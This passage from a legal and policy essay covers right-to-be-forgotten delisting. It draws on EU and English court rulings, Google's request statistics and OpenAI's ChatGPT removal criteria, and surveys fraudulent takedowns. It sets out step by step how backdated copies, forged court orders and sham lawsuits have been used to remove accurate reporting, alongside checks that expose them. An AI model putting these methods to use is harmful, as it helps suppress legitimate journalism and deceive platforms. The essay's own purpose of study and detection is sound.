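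The Court also held that even if a search engine may keep a link to an outdated report of criminal proceedings, it must arrange the results so that pages showing the person's current legal position come first. Someone whose conviction was overturned on appeal could expect reports of the appeal to appear above reports of the original verdict.

Neither case settled what happens when the requester says a page is false and the search engine doesn't know whether it is. The Court considered that question in *TU and RE v Google*, decided on December 8, 2022. Two managers of a group of investment companies wanted Google to delist articles that criticised the group's investment model. They said the articles contained inaccurate claims. Other people had publicly accused the website that published the articles of running negative stories about companies and offering to remove them for money. Google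 refused to delist the articles, citing their professional context and saying it didn't know whether they were accurate.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), a press release on the judgment, sets out how it divided the work:

- The requester has to show that the information, or a significant part of it, is manifestly inaccurate.
- She only has to provide evidence that she can reasonably be expected to find. Google can't insist on a court ruling against the publisher.
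- If her evidence makes the inaccuracy obvious, Google must delist.
- If it doesn't, Google may refuse, and she can ask a regulator or court to investigate.
- Google doesn't have to look for facts that she hasn't supplied. If it learns that a regulator or court is considering the dispute, it must warn users about those proceedings.

Panopticon's *Erasure requests* (2022), a commentary by lawyers, describes this as an attempt to avoid burdening either side unreasonably. The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Pitruzzella, had wanted search engines to do more. He proposed that when a complaint was plausible but inconclusive, the search engine should, where possible, put it to the publisher and hear both sides.

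The Court's rejection of this idea is hard to reconcile with Article 18 of the GDPR, which lets a person who disputes the accuracy of data restrict its use while the controller verifies it. This implies that controllers can verify accuracy. Google certainly has the resources to email publishers. But a small publisher who received thousands of such emails might take down accurate articles to avoid the trouble, which would benefit requesters with something to hide.

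The Court's rule protects the public from people who merely assert that an unwelcome article is false, but it disadvantages honest people with poor evidence. Claire Martin is lucky that a professional register can certify that she was never suspended. If the article had said that she shouted at a patient, no register could disprove it, and Google could lawfully leave the link up.

### When Google has to justify itself

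A requester who can't prove that a page is false may still get it delisted by objecting for another reason, for instance that an old article comes up whenever she applies for a job. The EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) explain that under the GDPR, the search engine must then show compelling grounds for keeping the link, whereas the earlier directive required the requester to show compelling grounds for delisting it.

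The two burdens don't conflict because they apply to different disputes. Claire Martin has to prove that the article is false, while Google has to defend its claim that people need to find the article by searching for her name. If she proves a significant falsehood, she wins outright, because the Court doesn't count freedom of information in favour of keeping the article in those results. If she can't, Google still has to weigh the other factors.

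A practising dentist's request would probably fail at that second stage. An earlier version of the guidelines, the EDPB's *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2019), lists facts that favour delisting, including that the person has no role in public life, that the information is unrelated to her work, that it is opinion rather than verified fact, and that it concerns a minor offence from long ago. A recent suspension directly concerns a dentist's work, and patients have an obvious reason to want to know about it.

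The EDPB's factsheet *Search engine delisting* (June 2026) gives easier cases. A search engine should delist a company directory that still names someone who left ten years ago. It should usually delist an embarrassing forum post that an adult wrote at 14. It may refuse a senior official who wants to hide an article about a recent corruption scandal in their office. None of these outcomes depends on the requester's private intentions, so the search engine could refuse the official even if their privacy concerns were sincere.

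### Two businessmen with old convictions

In April 2018, the English High Court decided two similar removal requests differently. Two businessmen, known as NT1 and NT2 because naming them would have defeated the purpose of the case, wanted Google to stop showing reports of their crimes in searches for their names. Their convictions were many years old and "spent", meaning that English law treats the offender for most purposes as if the conviction had never happened. The court applied the data protection law that preceded the GDPR.

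NT1 first asked Google to remove six links in June 2014, a month after *Google Spain*, as Costello (2018) recounts. Google did not answer until October, when it delisted one link and refused to delist the other five. It then declined to reconsider. His solicitors asked again and got the same answer, so he sued.

*NT1 & NT2 v Google LLC* (2018), an official summary from the Judiciary of England and Wales, gives Mr Justice Warby's reasons for rejecting NT1's claim and ordering Google to delist the links about NT2.

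| | NT1 | NT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Offence | Conspiracy to account falsely | Conspiracy to carry out surveillance |
| Sentence | Four years | Six months |
| Plea | Convicted after a trial | Guilty |
| Attitude since | Has not accepted his guilt and shows no remorse | Acknowledges his guilt and has expressed genuine remorse |
| Current work | Still in business, where his honesty matters | In quite a different field |
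| Complaints of inaccuracy | All six failed | His only one succeeded |
| Outcome | Links stay | Links delisted |

A reviewer could have seen much of this difference from the public record of the offences, sentences and pleas. A four-year sentence for dishonesty is more relevant to a businessman's customers than a six-month sentence for a different kind of offence. The judge noted that if NT1's sentence had been any longer, his conviction wouldn't have been spent.

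The rest came out at trial, where the judge heard evidence from NT2 and found him honest and generally reliable. He found that NT1 had misled the public and the court, and that the links reduced the risk that he would mislead people again. A web form cannot establish remorse, because NT1 would presumably also have said he was sorry if Google had asked.

In both cases, the judge rejected Google's argument that the claim was an abuse of the court's process. NT1 was entitled to ask for removal but lost because the public still had a use for the information. NT2 won, but the judge awarded him no compensation because Google had taken reasonable care, even though it was wrong to refuse his request.

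### What Google's figures show

Trials like this are very rare compared with the number of requests. Google's *Requests to delist content under European privacy law* reports 1,728,375 requests by February 16, 2025, covering 6,809,234 URLs. Google had delisted 51.3 percent of the URLs it had decided on. It received about 178,000 requests in the year to that date, up from about 125,000 in the year to February 2019.

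More recent figures from Poland suggest that growth has sped up. Polskie Radio's *Surge in Polish requests to remove search results* (2026), which relies on a newspaper's account of Google's data, reported nearly 24,200 requests in 2025, up from roughly 13,800 in 2024. Google approved about half. The report attributes the increase partly to AI, which can copy false content more quickly and widely.

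Google has sorted requesters into categories since 2016. Private individuals made 90.7 percent of requests. Minors made 53,368, and companies and other corporate entities made 24,506. Politicians and government officials made 24,034, fewer than one request in fifty.

Politicians who do try rarely succeed. Bertram and colleagues analysed 3.2 million URLs that people asked Google to delist between May 2014 and May 2019. For requests from 2016 on, Google delisted 46.5 percent of the URLs that private individuals submitted and 77.2 percent of those from minors. For politicians and officials the rate was 13.2 percent, and for companies, which have no standing, it was zero. What the page contained mattered even more:

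| What the page contained | Share of requested URLs that Google delisted |
|---|---|
| Home address, contact details or images | 96.8% |
| Health, sexual orientation, ethnicity, belief or politics | 92.6% |
| Crime | 48.2% |
| Something the requester wrote | 34.4% |
| Neutral information about the requester's work | 20.7% |
| Professional wrongdoing | 19.5% |
| Political activity or criticism of it | 3.4% |

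Claire Martin's article would fall under professional wrongdoing, a category that also includes acquittals. Google refuses to remove about four in five URLs in this category, so a dentist in her position is unlikely to succeed without good evidence.

Bertram and colleagues found that 1,000 requesters, or 0.2 percent of the total, submitted 16.3 percent of all URLs and accounted for 23.4 percent of delistings. Most were law firms and reputation-management companies, along with some people who had a large online presence. These figures imply that Google granted about 64 percent of the URLs they submitted and about 41 percent of everyone else's.

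So filing in bulk is a poor sign of abuse. Firms that file requests for a living probably choose stronger cases and make fewer mistakes on the form. They may also be better at presenting weak cases, and we can't tell from the figures how much each explanation contributes.

Google gives a similar figure on its own site, saying that 1 percent of requesters account for about 20 percent of URLs. It dates this to January 2018 but puts the number of those URLs at 1.4 million. Google had received only about 2.3 million URLs in total by then, so either the date or the number must be wrong.

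### Why a refusal isn't a sign of abuse

Most refusals have mundane explanations, so these statistics don't show that half of all requests are illegitimate. Bertram and colleagues report that Google rejected 25.8 percent of requests filed after 2016 because of errors by the requester, such as giving Facebook's address instead of a particular profile's.

Out of every 100 URLs, Google delisted about 45, refused about 26 because someone had made a mistake, and refused about 29 for other reasons. The last group includes requests from people like NT1, but also honest and reasonable requests that Google refused because the public interest was stronger, and requests from people whom it directed to a better tool, such as a social network's privacy settings.

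Easy cases also inflate the approval rate. A fifth of the URLs that reviewers classified by content didn't mention the requester in the text, and Google delisted every one of those. Nobody's freedom of information was at stake in these cases, so they don't show how Google resolves real conflicts.

About 900,000 of the URLs in Google's 2025 total, or 13 percent, have no outcome because they are still waiting for review or for more information. That is more than a year's worth of incoming URLs. If Google still decides most cases within days, many of these must be waiting for an answer that the requester never sent. Some of those requesters may have been impostors who gave up when Google asked a question, but they are at least as likely to have been ordinary people who missed an email or couldn't find a document.

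Google's figures leave out the clearest abuse. According to its *Search removals under European privacy law visible changes*, the company stopped counting spam requests, which people submitted with automated systems, in July 2017 because they had inflated the totals. The totals now give a better picture of genuine demand, but they omit the most useful number for measuring how often people attack the system. Google's reviewers have also caught individual frauds, including forged court documents, but Google publishes no count of them.

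The categories also depend on Google's judgement. Google classifies requesters from what they say about themselves and from public information such as the page in question. It uses "private individual" when no other label fits, so a local official whom the reviewer doesn't recognise counts as private. In 2015, the Guardian found early figures of this kind in the code of Google's website, and Google said they came from a test it had dropped because the data wasn't reliable enough to publish (Davidson, 2015, *This is the group that most wants to be forgotten by Google*).

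Despite these faults, Google's figures are far more useful than what OpenAI offers, because OpenAI doesn't count requests about ChatGPT's answers separately. Outsiders can't find out what share of removal requests OpenAI grants, or whether that share differs between groups such as politicians and dentists.

### OpenAI's version of the criteria

OpenAI does publish the factors that it weighs, and anyone who has read Google's will recognise most of them.

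| | Google (search) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) |
|---|---|---|
| Work or public role | Less likely to remove criticism of how someone does their job | Information tied to a person's work is more likely to stay relevant |
| Official sources | Defers strongly to a government that keeps a page online | Gives weight to official sources, but not indefinitely |
| Journalism | Considers journalists' judgement of what is newsworthy | Asks whether the information contributes to reporting on important matters |
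| Convictions | Asks whether the link is strictly necessary, and considers when convictions become spent | Considers the outcome, the time passed and the public interest |
| Harm to the person | Not a separate factor | Considers private life, safety and future opportunities |
| Truth | Not in a good position to judge; defers significantly to court rulings | Judges from the evidence sent; cannot investigate disputed facts |

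Neither company gives the factors fixed weights. OpenAI says that a single heavily weighted factor can outweigh several others, which makes its decisions hard to predict. Its written policy is somewhat more generous than the other company's, because it considers harm to the requester separately and defers less to official records. Only figures on its decisions could show whether it is also more generous in practice.

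The most important similarity is in how OpenAI and search engines treat disputed facts. OpenAI's position that it can't investigate them closely follows what the Court of Justice said about search engines in *TU and RE*. Ulgen (2023), in *Case C-460/20, TU, RE v. Google LLC (C.J.E.U.)*, summarises a search engine's duty as checking the merits of a request, without having to investigate the facts or question the publisher. OpenAI's position is reasonable for an article that ChatGPT found on the web, because OpenAI knows no more than Google does about what happened at a dental practice in Lyon.

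The position is much weaker when the model has made something up. In *TU and RE*, the managers could have sued the separate publisher that wrote the articles, and that publisher might have had notes and witnesses. When ChatGPT invents a suspension, Claire Martin has no publisher to get a ruling against, because the sentence came only from the developer, which says it can't look into it.

OpenAI can also test the claim by asking ChatGPT neutral questions many times. The results would suggest whether the sentence has any source. Because that is a question about its own product, OpenAI wouldn't have to call witnesses or investigate her practice.

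If the claim has no source, OpenAI should not need much more from her. A person who has never been suspended can often get a certificate that says so, but many invented claims are about things nobody certifies, like an affair or a quarrel with a patient. Asking her to prove that such a thing never happened would turn away almost every honest requester. It would also stop few dishonest ones, since a real event would usually have left a trace that OpenAI could find, though a model can also learn something true from a page that has since disappeared. OpenAI could still ask for evidence when its tests are inconclusive.

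### A link and a sentence

A search engine can stop one page from appearing in results for one name, which makes removal requests convenient to handle. The requester sends a URL, the reviewer opens the same page, and either of them can later check whether the link is gone.

A language model has no such unit, because it doesn't store the claim about Claire Martin at an address. It can word the claim as "suspended", "lost her licence" or "had to stop practising for a while", so if OpenAI filters one wording, it will miss others. A broad filter might also block "Claire Martin was never suspended", which she would want people to read.

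The comparison with search engines works well when ChatGPT searches the web. OpenAI could then do almost exactly what Google does and ignore a particular page whenever someone asks about a particular name. The request can include a URL, so both sides can examine the same evidence.

A chatbot's answer is more like the pictures in *TU and RE* than like a search result. The two managers in that case had also complained about thumbnails, small photographs of themselves that Google displayed without the articles around them. The Court of Justice of the European Union called this a particularly significant interference with their privacy. It told Google to judge the pictures by their own value as information, together with any text displayed beside them, and to disregard the context of the original page. ChatGPT likewise takes a fact out of an article and presents it alone. A news story might say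 that a dentist's suspension lasted a week and ended in an apology, while the chatbot mentions only the suspension.

By that reasoning, OpenAI should judge the sentence ChatGPT wrote, even if the article behind it is fair. No court has yet said so about a chatbot, and the EDPB's guidelines cover only search engines. But *Google Spain* rested on the concern that a list of links lets a stranger compile a profile of someone, and ChatGPT writes that profile for the stranger.

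The two remedies also differ in how much they hide. Google gives the example of a John Smith who wants an article about his trip to Paris delisted. The article disappears from searches for "john smith" but still appears in searches for "trip to paris". This limits the harm of a mistaken delisting. If a dentist who really was suspended fools a reviewer, a careful patient can still find the article by searching for suspended dentists in Lyon.

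OpenAI promises more than this. When it grants a request, it aims to keep the information out of ChatGPT's responses, and it states no exception for questions that leave out the name. That's the right remedy when ChatGPT has made the information up. Claire Martin would gain very little if ChatGPT stopped repeating the accusation when people asked about her but still listed her among Lyon's suspended dentists.

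If OpenAI wrongly grants a request to remove true information, it hides more than Google would. OpenAI has borrowed criteria that courts and regulators developed for a weaker remedy, so it should either require a stronger case before removing true information or limit the removal to questions that name the person. An article containing the information would still be on the web and in search results, which reduces the harm, but only for people who look there.

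Delisting can also be too broad in what it hides. *Five years of the Right to be Forgotten*, a set of slides by Thomas, Bertram and colleagues on the Google study, describes a former politician who asked Google to delist three articles about his departure from politics over a drug scandal. Google agreed because the articles also gave his home address. It could not hide the address alone, so people searching for his name no longer found the articles' account of the scandal either. A chatbot composes each answer anew and could in principle leave out the address while still describing the scandal. To do that, OpenAI would need a much finer filter than the one that ended conversations at the name David Mayer.

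## Removal requests made by deception

The best-documented fraudulent removal requests targeted search engines, web hosts and publishers, and most relied on copyright or defamation law. Those laws appeal to fraudsters because a successful complaint can remove a page from all of Google's results, while a European delisting hides it only in searches for one name. Someone trying to deceive OpenAI would similarly need a plausible requester, convincing documents and a legal reason.

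### Backdated copies

Suppose the Claire Martin who really was suspended wants Google to hide a newspaper article about it. The article is accurate and recent, so a privacy request would probably fail. She could try a copyright fraud instead:

1. She copies the article onto a blog and gives the copy an earlier date than the newspaper's.
2. She sends Google a notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law on online copyright complaints, saying that the newspaper copied her blog.
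3. If Google believes her, it removes the newspaper's article from its search results.
4. She deletes the blog post, so the story doesn't survive there either.

Shreya Tewari, a researcher at Harvard's Lumen project, which archives takedown notices, found nearly 34,000 notices that seemed to use this method. Lumen received them between June 2019 and January 2022. They came from just 30 senders, according to Techdirt's *Copyright As Censorship* (2022). The notices targeted 550 domains, mostly news sites, and much of the material concerned alleged corruption, sexual harassment or other misconduct by the same group of people.

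Many of these attempts may have failed. *The Gravediggers* (Rueckert, 2023) reports that Tewari also found that the tactic had illegitimately removed more than 300 articles.

In an earlier pilot study, Lumen examined 42 notices and exposed false dates by checking archived pages and the history of the domains. Anyone can backdate a blog post, but a domain registered in May can't have published an article in March. The check requires almost nothing of an honest copyright owner. However, web archives miss many small sites, so the lack of an archived copy doesn't prove fraud.

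Repeated wording is another clue. Tax Policy Associates' *The invisible campaign to censor the internet* (2024) traced 180 notices with identical wording to companies that didn't exist. Lumen's *Takedowns* (2024) found nine texts repeated across almost 60,000 requests. Identical letters from one agent's clients can be innocent, but it is suspicious when supposedly unrelated companies describe the theft of their own work in the same words.

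### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Some fraudsters now file copyright claims without first making a copy of the article to pass off as the original. In June 2026, an entity called DRF Corp told Google that the trade publication Press Gazette had copied its content "word for word". The supposed original was a Reddit post about online casinos, while Press Gazette's article was about AI-generated reporters on football websites owned by a marketing company, Clickout Media. Google removed the article from its results anyway, according to *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026). It restored the article by July 2.

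Google had removed an earlier Press Gazette investigation of Clickout Media in March, after an anonymous complaint that it had copied an unrelated article on The Verge. Nobody has shown who was behind either complaint. A reviewer who opened both pages would have seen that the claims were false.

Waugh (2026) reports in *US copyright law has been weaponised to silence reporting around the world* that DRF filed more than 10,000 requests. Sellers on Fiverr, a freelance marketplace, offer takedowns for as little as €20 each. Pedro Dias, who used to work on search quality at Google, told Waugh that a sender who files 1,000 automated claims has won if ten succeed.

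Waugh also cites research suggesting that 100 reviewers at Google handle more than a million DMCA requests a day. Without software, each reviewer would have less than three seconds per request in an eight-hour day. Google says that the vast majority of its DMCA removals come from senders with a record of valid requests. That is probably true, but a publisher can still lose a page to a false request from a new sender.

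Press Gazette recovered its March article about a day after contacting Google, but Helsinki Times (2026) reported in October that false claims had hidden articles on its own and affiliated sites for months while its objections sat in a queue. *Pollen tried to remove my article about CEO Callum Negus-Fancey* (Orosz, 2026) describes a false notice against Orosz's investigation of Pollen, a failed events company. Orosz blames Pollen, but the sender's identity is unproven.

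Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Censorship whac-a-mole* describes a 2025 case in which someone abused one of Google's own removal tools, without making a copyright claim, to remove one of the foundation's articles from search results. It has not been proven who did this. The article covered a campaign to suppress reporting on a San Francisco technology executive's arrest on suspicion of domestic violence. Prosecutors never charged him, and a court later sealed the arrest report, so a privacy request might have had some merit in Europe.

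Search Engine Journal's *Google’s DMCA Removal System Is Being Exploited To Erase Real Pages* describes a bug in a public tool for removing URLs. Anonymous attackers used the bug to delist pages that were still online, and one site lost more than 400 articles. Google needed a reliable way to check whether each page was gone, which didn't require knowing who made the request.

### Forged orders and sham lawsuits

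Google often delists a page when someone sends it a court order declaring the page libellous, although US law doesn't require this. In 2016, it received what looked like a judgment from Miami-Dade County against Celia Ampel, a business reporter, and removed her article from its results. The case number belonged to a different lawsuit, and the company named in the order had never sued her.

The law professor Eugene Volokh found more than 90 apparent forgeries among documents sent to Google and other platforms. He summarises this research in *Someone Trying to Vanish My Article About People Trying to Vanish Articles*, a post on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy about someone who tried to get the research delisted with a false copyright notice.

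Some forgeries were careless. In March 2017, someone sent Google a court order against a news article and a petition in Connecticut. The Volokh Conspiracy reports that the case did not exist and that the state court had no judge by the name on the order.

Michael Arnstein, a Manhattan businessman, ran a similar fraud for three years. He and others forged a federal judge's signature on more than ten orders, which he sent to Google to hide bad reviews of his business. He pleaded guilty and received nine months in prison and a $20,000 fine, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan Businessman Sentenced To Nine Months In Prison*.

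A sham lawsuit is harder to detect because it produces a genuine court order. A reputation company sues an invented person, then sends the court a confession in that person's name. The judge sees two parties who agree and signs the order. In another version, the defendant is real but falsely claims to have written the page. In a third, the plaintiff makes no serious attempt to find the author and wins when nobody turns up.

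Volokh found about 30 possible cases with fake defendants, over 30 with apparently false authors and about 60 in which the plaintiff seemed to have barely looked for the defendant. He says the evidence is less clear for the last two groups. The Volokh Conspiracy reported that 15 of an earlier set of about 25 suspicious lawsuits gave an address for the defendant, but an investigator could not find any of those defendants. Lumen (2017) reported that the Texas attorney general later sued the company Solvera Group over lawsuits with fictitious parties.

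For 2012 to October 2016, Volokh counted over 200 fraudulent or highly suspicious submissions alongside about 700 that looked legitimate. Harvard Law School's *Shine On* describes this result as nearly 200 suspect orders out of 700. By either count, more than a fifth were suspect. That rate is far higher than any shown for ordinary privacy requests, perhaps because a court order gets results that a plain request doesn't.

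Volokh advises looking for the order in the court's records and, if possible, asking the page's author about it. Checking the records catches forgeries, and asking the author can catch sham lawsuits. But an honest person may have an order from a sealed case, such as one that expunged a criminal record, and the court will confirm only that the file is sealed. A company that insists on a public record would turn that person away. The same problem would arise in France, where courts publish judgments without the parties' names, so a developer would have to write to the court.

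### Eliminalia

Eliminalia, a Spanish reputation firm, used privacy law as well as copyright. Forbidden Stories, a group that continues the work of murdered and threatened journalists, obtained nearly 50,000 of Eliminalia's internal documents and published its findings in February 2023. The documents named about 1,500 current and former clients, including people convicted of serious crimes.

Daniel Sánchez, a journalist at the Mexican news site Página 66, wrote an article that linked a surveillance contractor to corruption and tax fraud. The founder of the contractor's parent company paid Eliminalia more than €12,000 to remove 13 articles, including Sánchez's. Someone signing as the "Compliance Department" of the European Union then emailed Sánchez, claiming that his article broke the GDPR. He left it online on the advice of a press-freedom group.

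In January 2020, someone complained to Digital Ocean, Sánchez's web host, that he had copied the article. The complaint linked to a backdated copy under the name of a supposed marketing expert, who later told Forbidden Stories that someone had used his name without permission. Digital Ocean told Sánchez to remove the article or lose the whole site, and he removed it.

Eliminalia also pursued Qurium, a Swedish non-profit that hosts independent media. Someone calling himself Raúl Soto wrote to Qurium, claiming to represent the European Commission. One of his targets was The Elephant, a Kenyan site that had published an investigation into alleged corruption. Qurium traced the street address in his signature to a rented office in Brussels, according to Rest of World's *Exposed documents reveal how the powerful clean up their digital past* (2022). The Elephant's *Dark Web* (2021) reported that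 the emails came from IP addresses associated with Eliminalia. Rueckert describes "Soto" as a pseudonym of an Eliminalia employee in Ukraine.

When Eliminalia couldn't get a page removed, it tried to make the page harder to find. Qurium (2023) identified 622 fake news sites that the firm appeared to use, with 3,350 articles naming its clients, mostly in flattering terms. Qurium linked one site to the firm through its registration record, which listed Eliminalia's director in Ukraine as the owner.

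In a 2019 email, an employee proposed articles about an imaginary professional with the same name as a client. Such articles could also mislead an AI developer by seeming to support a client's claim that an unflattering answer confused him with a namesake. A reviewer would need to check other sources to confirm that the namesake existed.

Eliminalia's French lawyers called the journalists' questions partial and dishonourable. Not every client was hiding something true. One said he had hired the firm over a politically motivated complaint, and prosecutors had dropped all the charges against him. About a month before the journalists published, the firm changed its name to Idata Protection. The European Federation of Journalists' *Open letter to the European Commission* (June 2023) warned of growing abuse of the GDPR against the press.

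### What a passport check would have caught

Every one of these frauds depended on a false identity, a false document or a false legal ground, and some combined them.

| Fraud | What was false | Check that could expose it | Would a passport check work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdated copy | The document, and often the sender's name | Domain history and archived pages | Only against an invented or borrowed name |
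| DRF Corp's notice | The legal ground | Opening both pages | It might deter the sender, but wouldn't test the claim |
| Arnstein's court orders | The document | Court records | No |
| Lawsuit against an invented person | The defendant | Tracing the defendant or asking the page's author | No |
| Lawsuit against a false author | The legal ground | Asking the page's author | No |
| "Raúl Soto" | The identity and official authority | Contacting the Commission independently | Probably |

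A passport check works best against people who use invented names, and it might have protected the marketing expert whose name appeared on the complaint against Sánchez. It would not have stopped Arnstein, who gave his real identity. Many people who want to hide a true story would also have to identify themselves for the request to make sense, so they would lie about something else.

OpenAI's removal form has this weakness. OpenAI requires proof of identity and says that a court decision showing information to be wrong or outdated may favour removal. The suspended dentist could send her genuine passport with a forged letter from the professional register saying that she was never suspended. OpenAI could catch this without investigating the suspension, by using contact details from the register's own website to ask whether the letter was real. This check would delay an honest dentist's request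 by a few days at most.

### Removal on a signed statement

US copyright law makes fraud easier because it relies heavily on what the sender of a takedown notice declares. Under section 512 of the Copyright Act, which the DMCA added, the sender must state a good-faith belief that the use of the material is unauthorised. The penalty for perjury applies only to the sender's claim to act for the copyright owner. A platform that promptly removes the material is protected from liability without having to decide whether the claim is valid.

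A publisher who objects must declare under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and provide contact details. The platform then waits 10 to 14 business days, in case the sender sues. For Sánchez, objecting could have meant a court case in Arizona that he couldn't afford.

Section 512(f) lets victims recover damages from someone who knowingly makes a false claim. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Congress that the provision had not curbed abuse (EFF, 2020). Courts ask whether the sender believed the claim, so careless senders usually escape liability. Deliberate fraudsters are often hard to find, and victims can't collect damages from a fictitious company. Google sued over fraudulent notices in 2023, but Search Engine Roundtable reports that the problem has grown since, and that some companies now blackmail sites with fake notices.

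Courtney Radsch, a researcher who has worked with targeted journalists, told Waugh that anyone filing a claim against a news outlet should provide evidence of copyright. She also suggested limiting how many claims someone can file at once. A limit would stop some mass fraud but also hinder a film studio with thousands of pirated copies to report. Requiring evidence seems the better first step, since a real owner can usually produce it.

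The Take It Down Act uses a similar system for intimate images shared without consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such an image and identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. Each violation carries a civil penalty of $53,088, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The law probably doesn't cover a private conversation with a chatbot, but it might cover a public feed of AI-generated images.

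The requester signs a statement that the image is non-consensual. The Act doesn't give the person who posted it a formal way to object, and it sets no specific penalty for a false request. It also protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so a cautious platform has good reason to delete first. The law firm ZwillGen notes that the Act offers little guidance on how much evidence a platform needs or how to handle disputed facts and newsworthy images. *America's dangerous, messy deepfakes crackdown is here* (Feiner, 2026) reports the fear that government censors will benefit more than victims.

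Victims have a strong case for fast removal. An intimate image can spread within hours and damage someone's education, career and relationships, as Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* explains. Copyright law often doesn't help them, because the copyright usually belongs to whoever took the picture, possibly an abusive ex-partner. Eric Gilbert and co-authors, whose research the Berkman Klein Center lists, argue for new laws that would speed up removal. Even under the new Act, victims have to find and report the images, and AI can produce new ones faster than they can do so.

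Requiring a passport would add to that burden and establish little. It could help show that the requester is the person in the picture, but not whether she consented to its publication. The crudest abuse should be easier to catch than it is under copyright law. If a person reviews the request, they can see at a glance that a newspaper article contains no intimate image.

There is still little evidence of how the Act works in practice. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces it, has sent warning letters and opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply, according to Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*. Those complaints may show how often platforms ignore victims, but not how often they remove lawful pictures. Techdirt says the process might help victims, be "wildly abused", or both, and that only the platforms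 will know. The Act doesn't require them to publish figures, and there seems to be no public count of false requests.

### Has anyone done this to a chatbot?

There appears to be no documented case of someone using a deceptive deletion request to hide facts of public interest from a chatbot. When ChatGPT stopped producing the name David Mayer, users guessed that a GDPR request was responsible, but The Independent got no explanation from OpenAI. Even if the users were right, a request to block a name isn't necessarily dishonest. noyb's complaint about a wrong date of birth isn't an example either, because the man it concerned wanted to correct an error.

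The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Researchers caught the copyright frauds because Google sends the copyright notices it receives to Lumen, where anyone can look for repeated names and wording. Google also puts a message at the bottom of a results page when it has removed something over copyright, and publishers may notice a drop in traffic. OpenAI doesn't publish the removal requests it receives. If it filtered a true fact out of ChatGPT's answers, a journalist who had reported that fact would probably never know.

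A fraudster may also not need to contact an AI developer. When Sánchez took down his article, he made it unavailable to any chatbot that later searched his site and any company that later crawled it for training data. If a search engine delists a page, chatbots that rely on that search engine can lose access to it too. In either case, the developer never receives a request it could check.

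## When a bad motive justifies refusal

People who use a GDPR right normally don't have to say why. A company can refuse a request because of a bad motive only if it can prove that the request is an abuse, which the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has made difficult. If a politician asks a developer to delete information about a scandal, the developer will usually do better to ask whether the public needs the information than to investigate the politician's motive.

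The leading case on whether requesters must give reasons is *FT v DW* (2023). A German patient suspected that his dentist had made mistakes in his treatment, and he asked for a copy of his records so that he could bring a claim against her. She insisted that he pay for it, as German law allowed. The CJEU ruled that he was entitled to a first copy free of charge, even though his purpose had nothing to do with data protection.

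One of the GDPR's recitals, the explanatory notes that precede its articles, describes access as a way for people to check that a company is using their data lawfully. The Court held that this recital can't narrow the right of access, and that a controller can't demand reasons for a request. It also noted that the German fee deterred people with legitimate reasons as well as people making needless requests.

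Deletion is a little different, because some grounds for erasure depend on facts about the requester. A user who withdraws consent needn't give a reason, but someone who objects to processing must rely on their "particular situation". For example, the Claire Martin who was never suspended might write that patients are cancelling appointments.

That would be her ground, while her motive might be to keep her patients, to sell the practice for a better price or to annoy OpenAI. OpenAI can ask for facts that support the ground, but under the reasoning in *FT v DW* it has no right to know her motive. Its form seems consistent with this, since it has no question about what she hopes to gain.

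### How the Court came to require proof of intention

Article 12(5) lets a controller refuse or charge for requests that it can prove are "manifestly unfounded or excessive". It mentions repetition as one sign of excess but doesn't define either term. The CJEU treats both kinds of request as forms of abuse of rights.

In February 2020, a man known as F R complained to the Austrian data protection authority that a company hadn't answered his access request within a month. The authority refused to deal with the complaint because he had sent it 77 similar ones about various companies in about 20 months, and regularly phoned to add more. It relied on Article 57(4), which lets regulators refuse excessive requests. Article 12(5) lets companies do the same, in much the same words.

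The CJEU held in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (2025) that the number of complaints alone didn't justify refusing them. If 77 companies ignore someone's requests, that person has good reason to complain about each one. The authority had to show an abusive intention, for example that F R was trying to paralyse it with complaints about companies he had no connection with. It also couldn't refuse on the grounds that he was taking up time other people needed, because EU countries have to give their regulators enough resources.

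Even after proving abuse, a regulator must justify its choice between charging a fee and refusing the request. The Court suggested that a regulator could try a fee first because it does less damage to people's rights, but did not require this.

In March 2023, TC, who lives in Austria, subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in the German town of Arnsberg. Thirteen days later he asked for access to his data. The optician refused within the one-month deadline, calling the request abusive. TC insisted and claimed €1,000 in compensation, so Brillen Rottler asked the local court to declare that it owed him nothing. The company cited reports, blog articles and lawyers' newsletters as evidence that TC did this systematically.

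The CJEU, in *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), held that even a person's first request to a company can be excessive. The company has to prove two things:

- **The request doesn't serve the purpose of the right.** It meets the formal conditions, but the person isn't trying to find out how the company uses their data or whether it does so lawfully.
- **The person intends to exploit the rules.** They have artificially created the conditions for gaining an advantage, such as compensation.

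The Court said that companies may rely on this only in exceptional cases and must demonstrate the abusive purpose "unequivocally". A court should look at whether the person had to provide the data, why they provided it, how soon the request followed and how they behaved. It can also consider public reports that the person has done the same to other companies, if other evidence supports those reports.

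The judgment also limits the compensation someone like TC can get. A person can claim compensation when a company wrongly refuses a request, even if the company hasn't misused any data. But they have to prove that they suffered harm, however small. They get nothing if their own conduct was the determining cause of that harm, as when they hand over data in order to complain about losing control of it.

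The Court said that a request may be abusive if it is made for some purpose other than checking how one's data is used. This seems to conflict with *FT v DW*, because the German patient had such a purpose. The best way to reconcile the cases is probably that his claim arose from his dental treatment, while TC's would arise only from how the company handled his request.

### What convinced the court in Arnsberg

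The case then went back to the local court, which ruled for the optician. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) lists the evidence the court relied on, much of which would also fit people making honest requests.

| Evidence against TC | Might an honest person do the same? |
|---|---|
| Public reports of a recurring pattern | Unlikely, if the reports are accurate |
| He lived in Vienna, but the newsletter mostly advertised discounts at German shops | Possibly; he said he regularly stayed in Düsseldorf |
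| He made the request soon after subscribing | Yes, if they regretted signing up |
| He gave his full name as well as his email address | Yes, most people fill in the boxes on a form |
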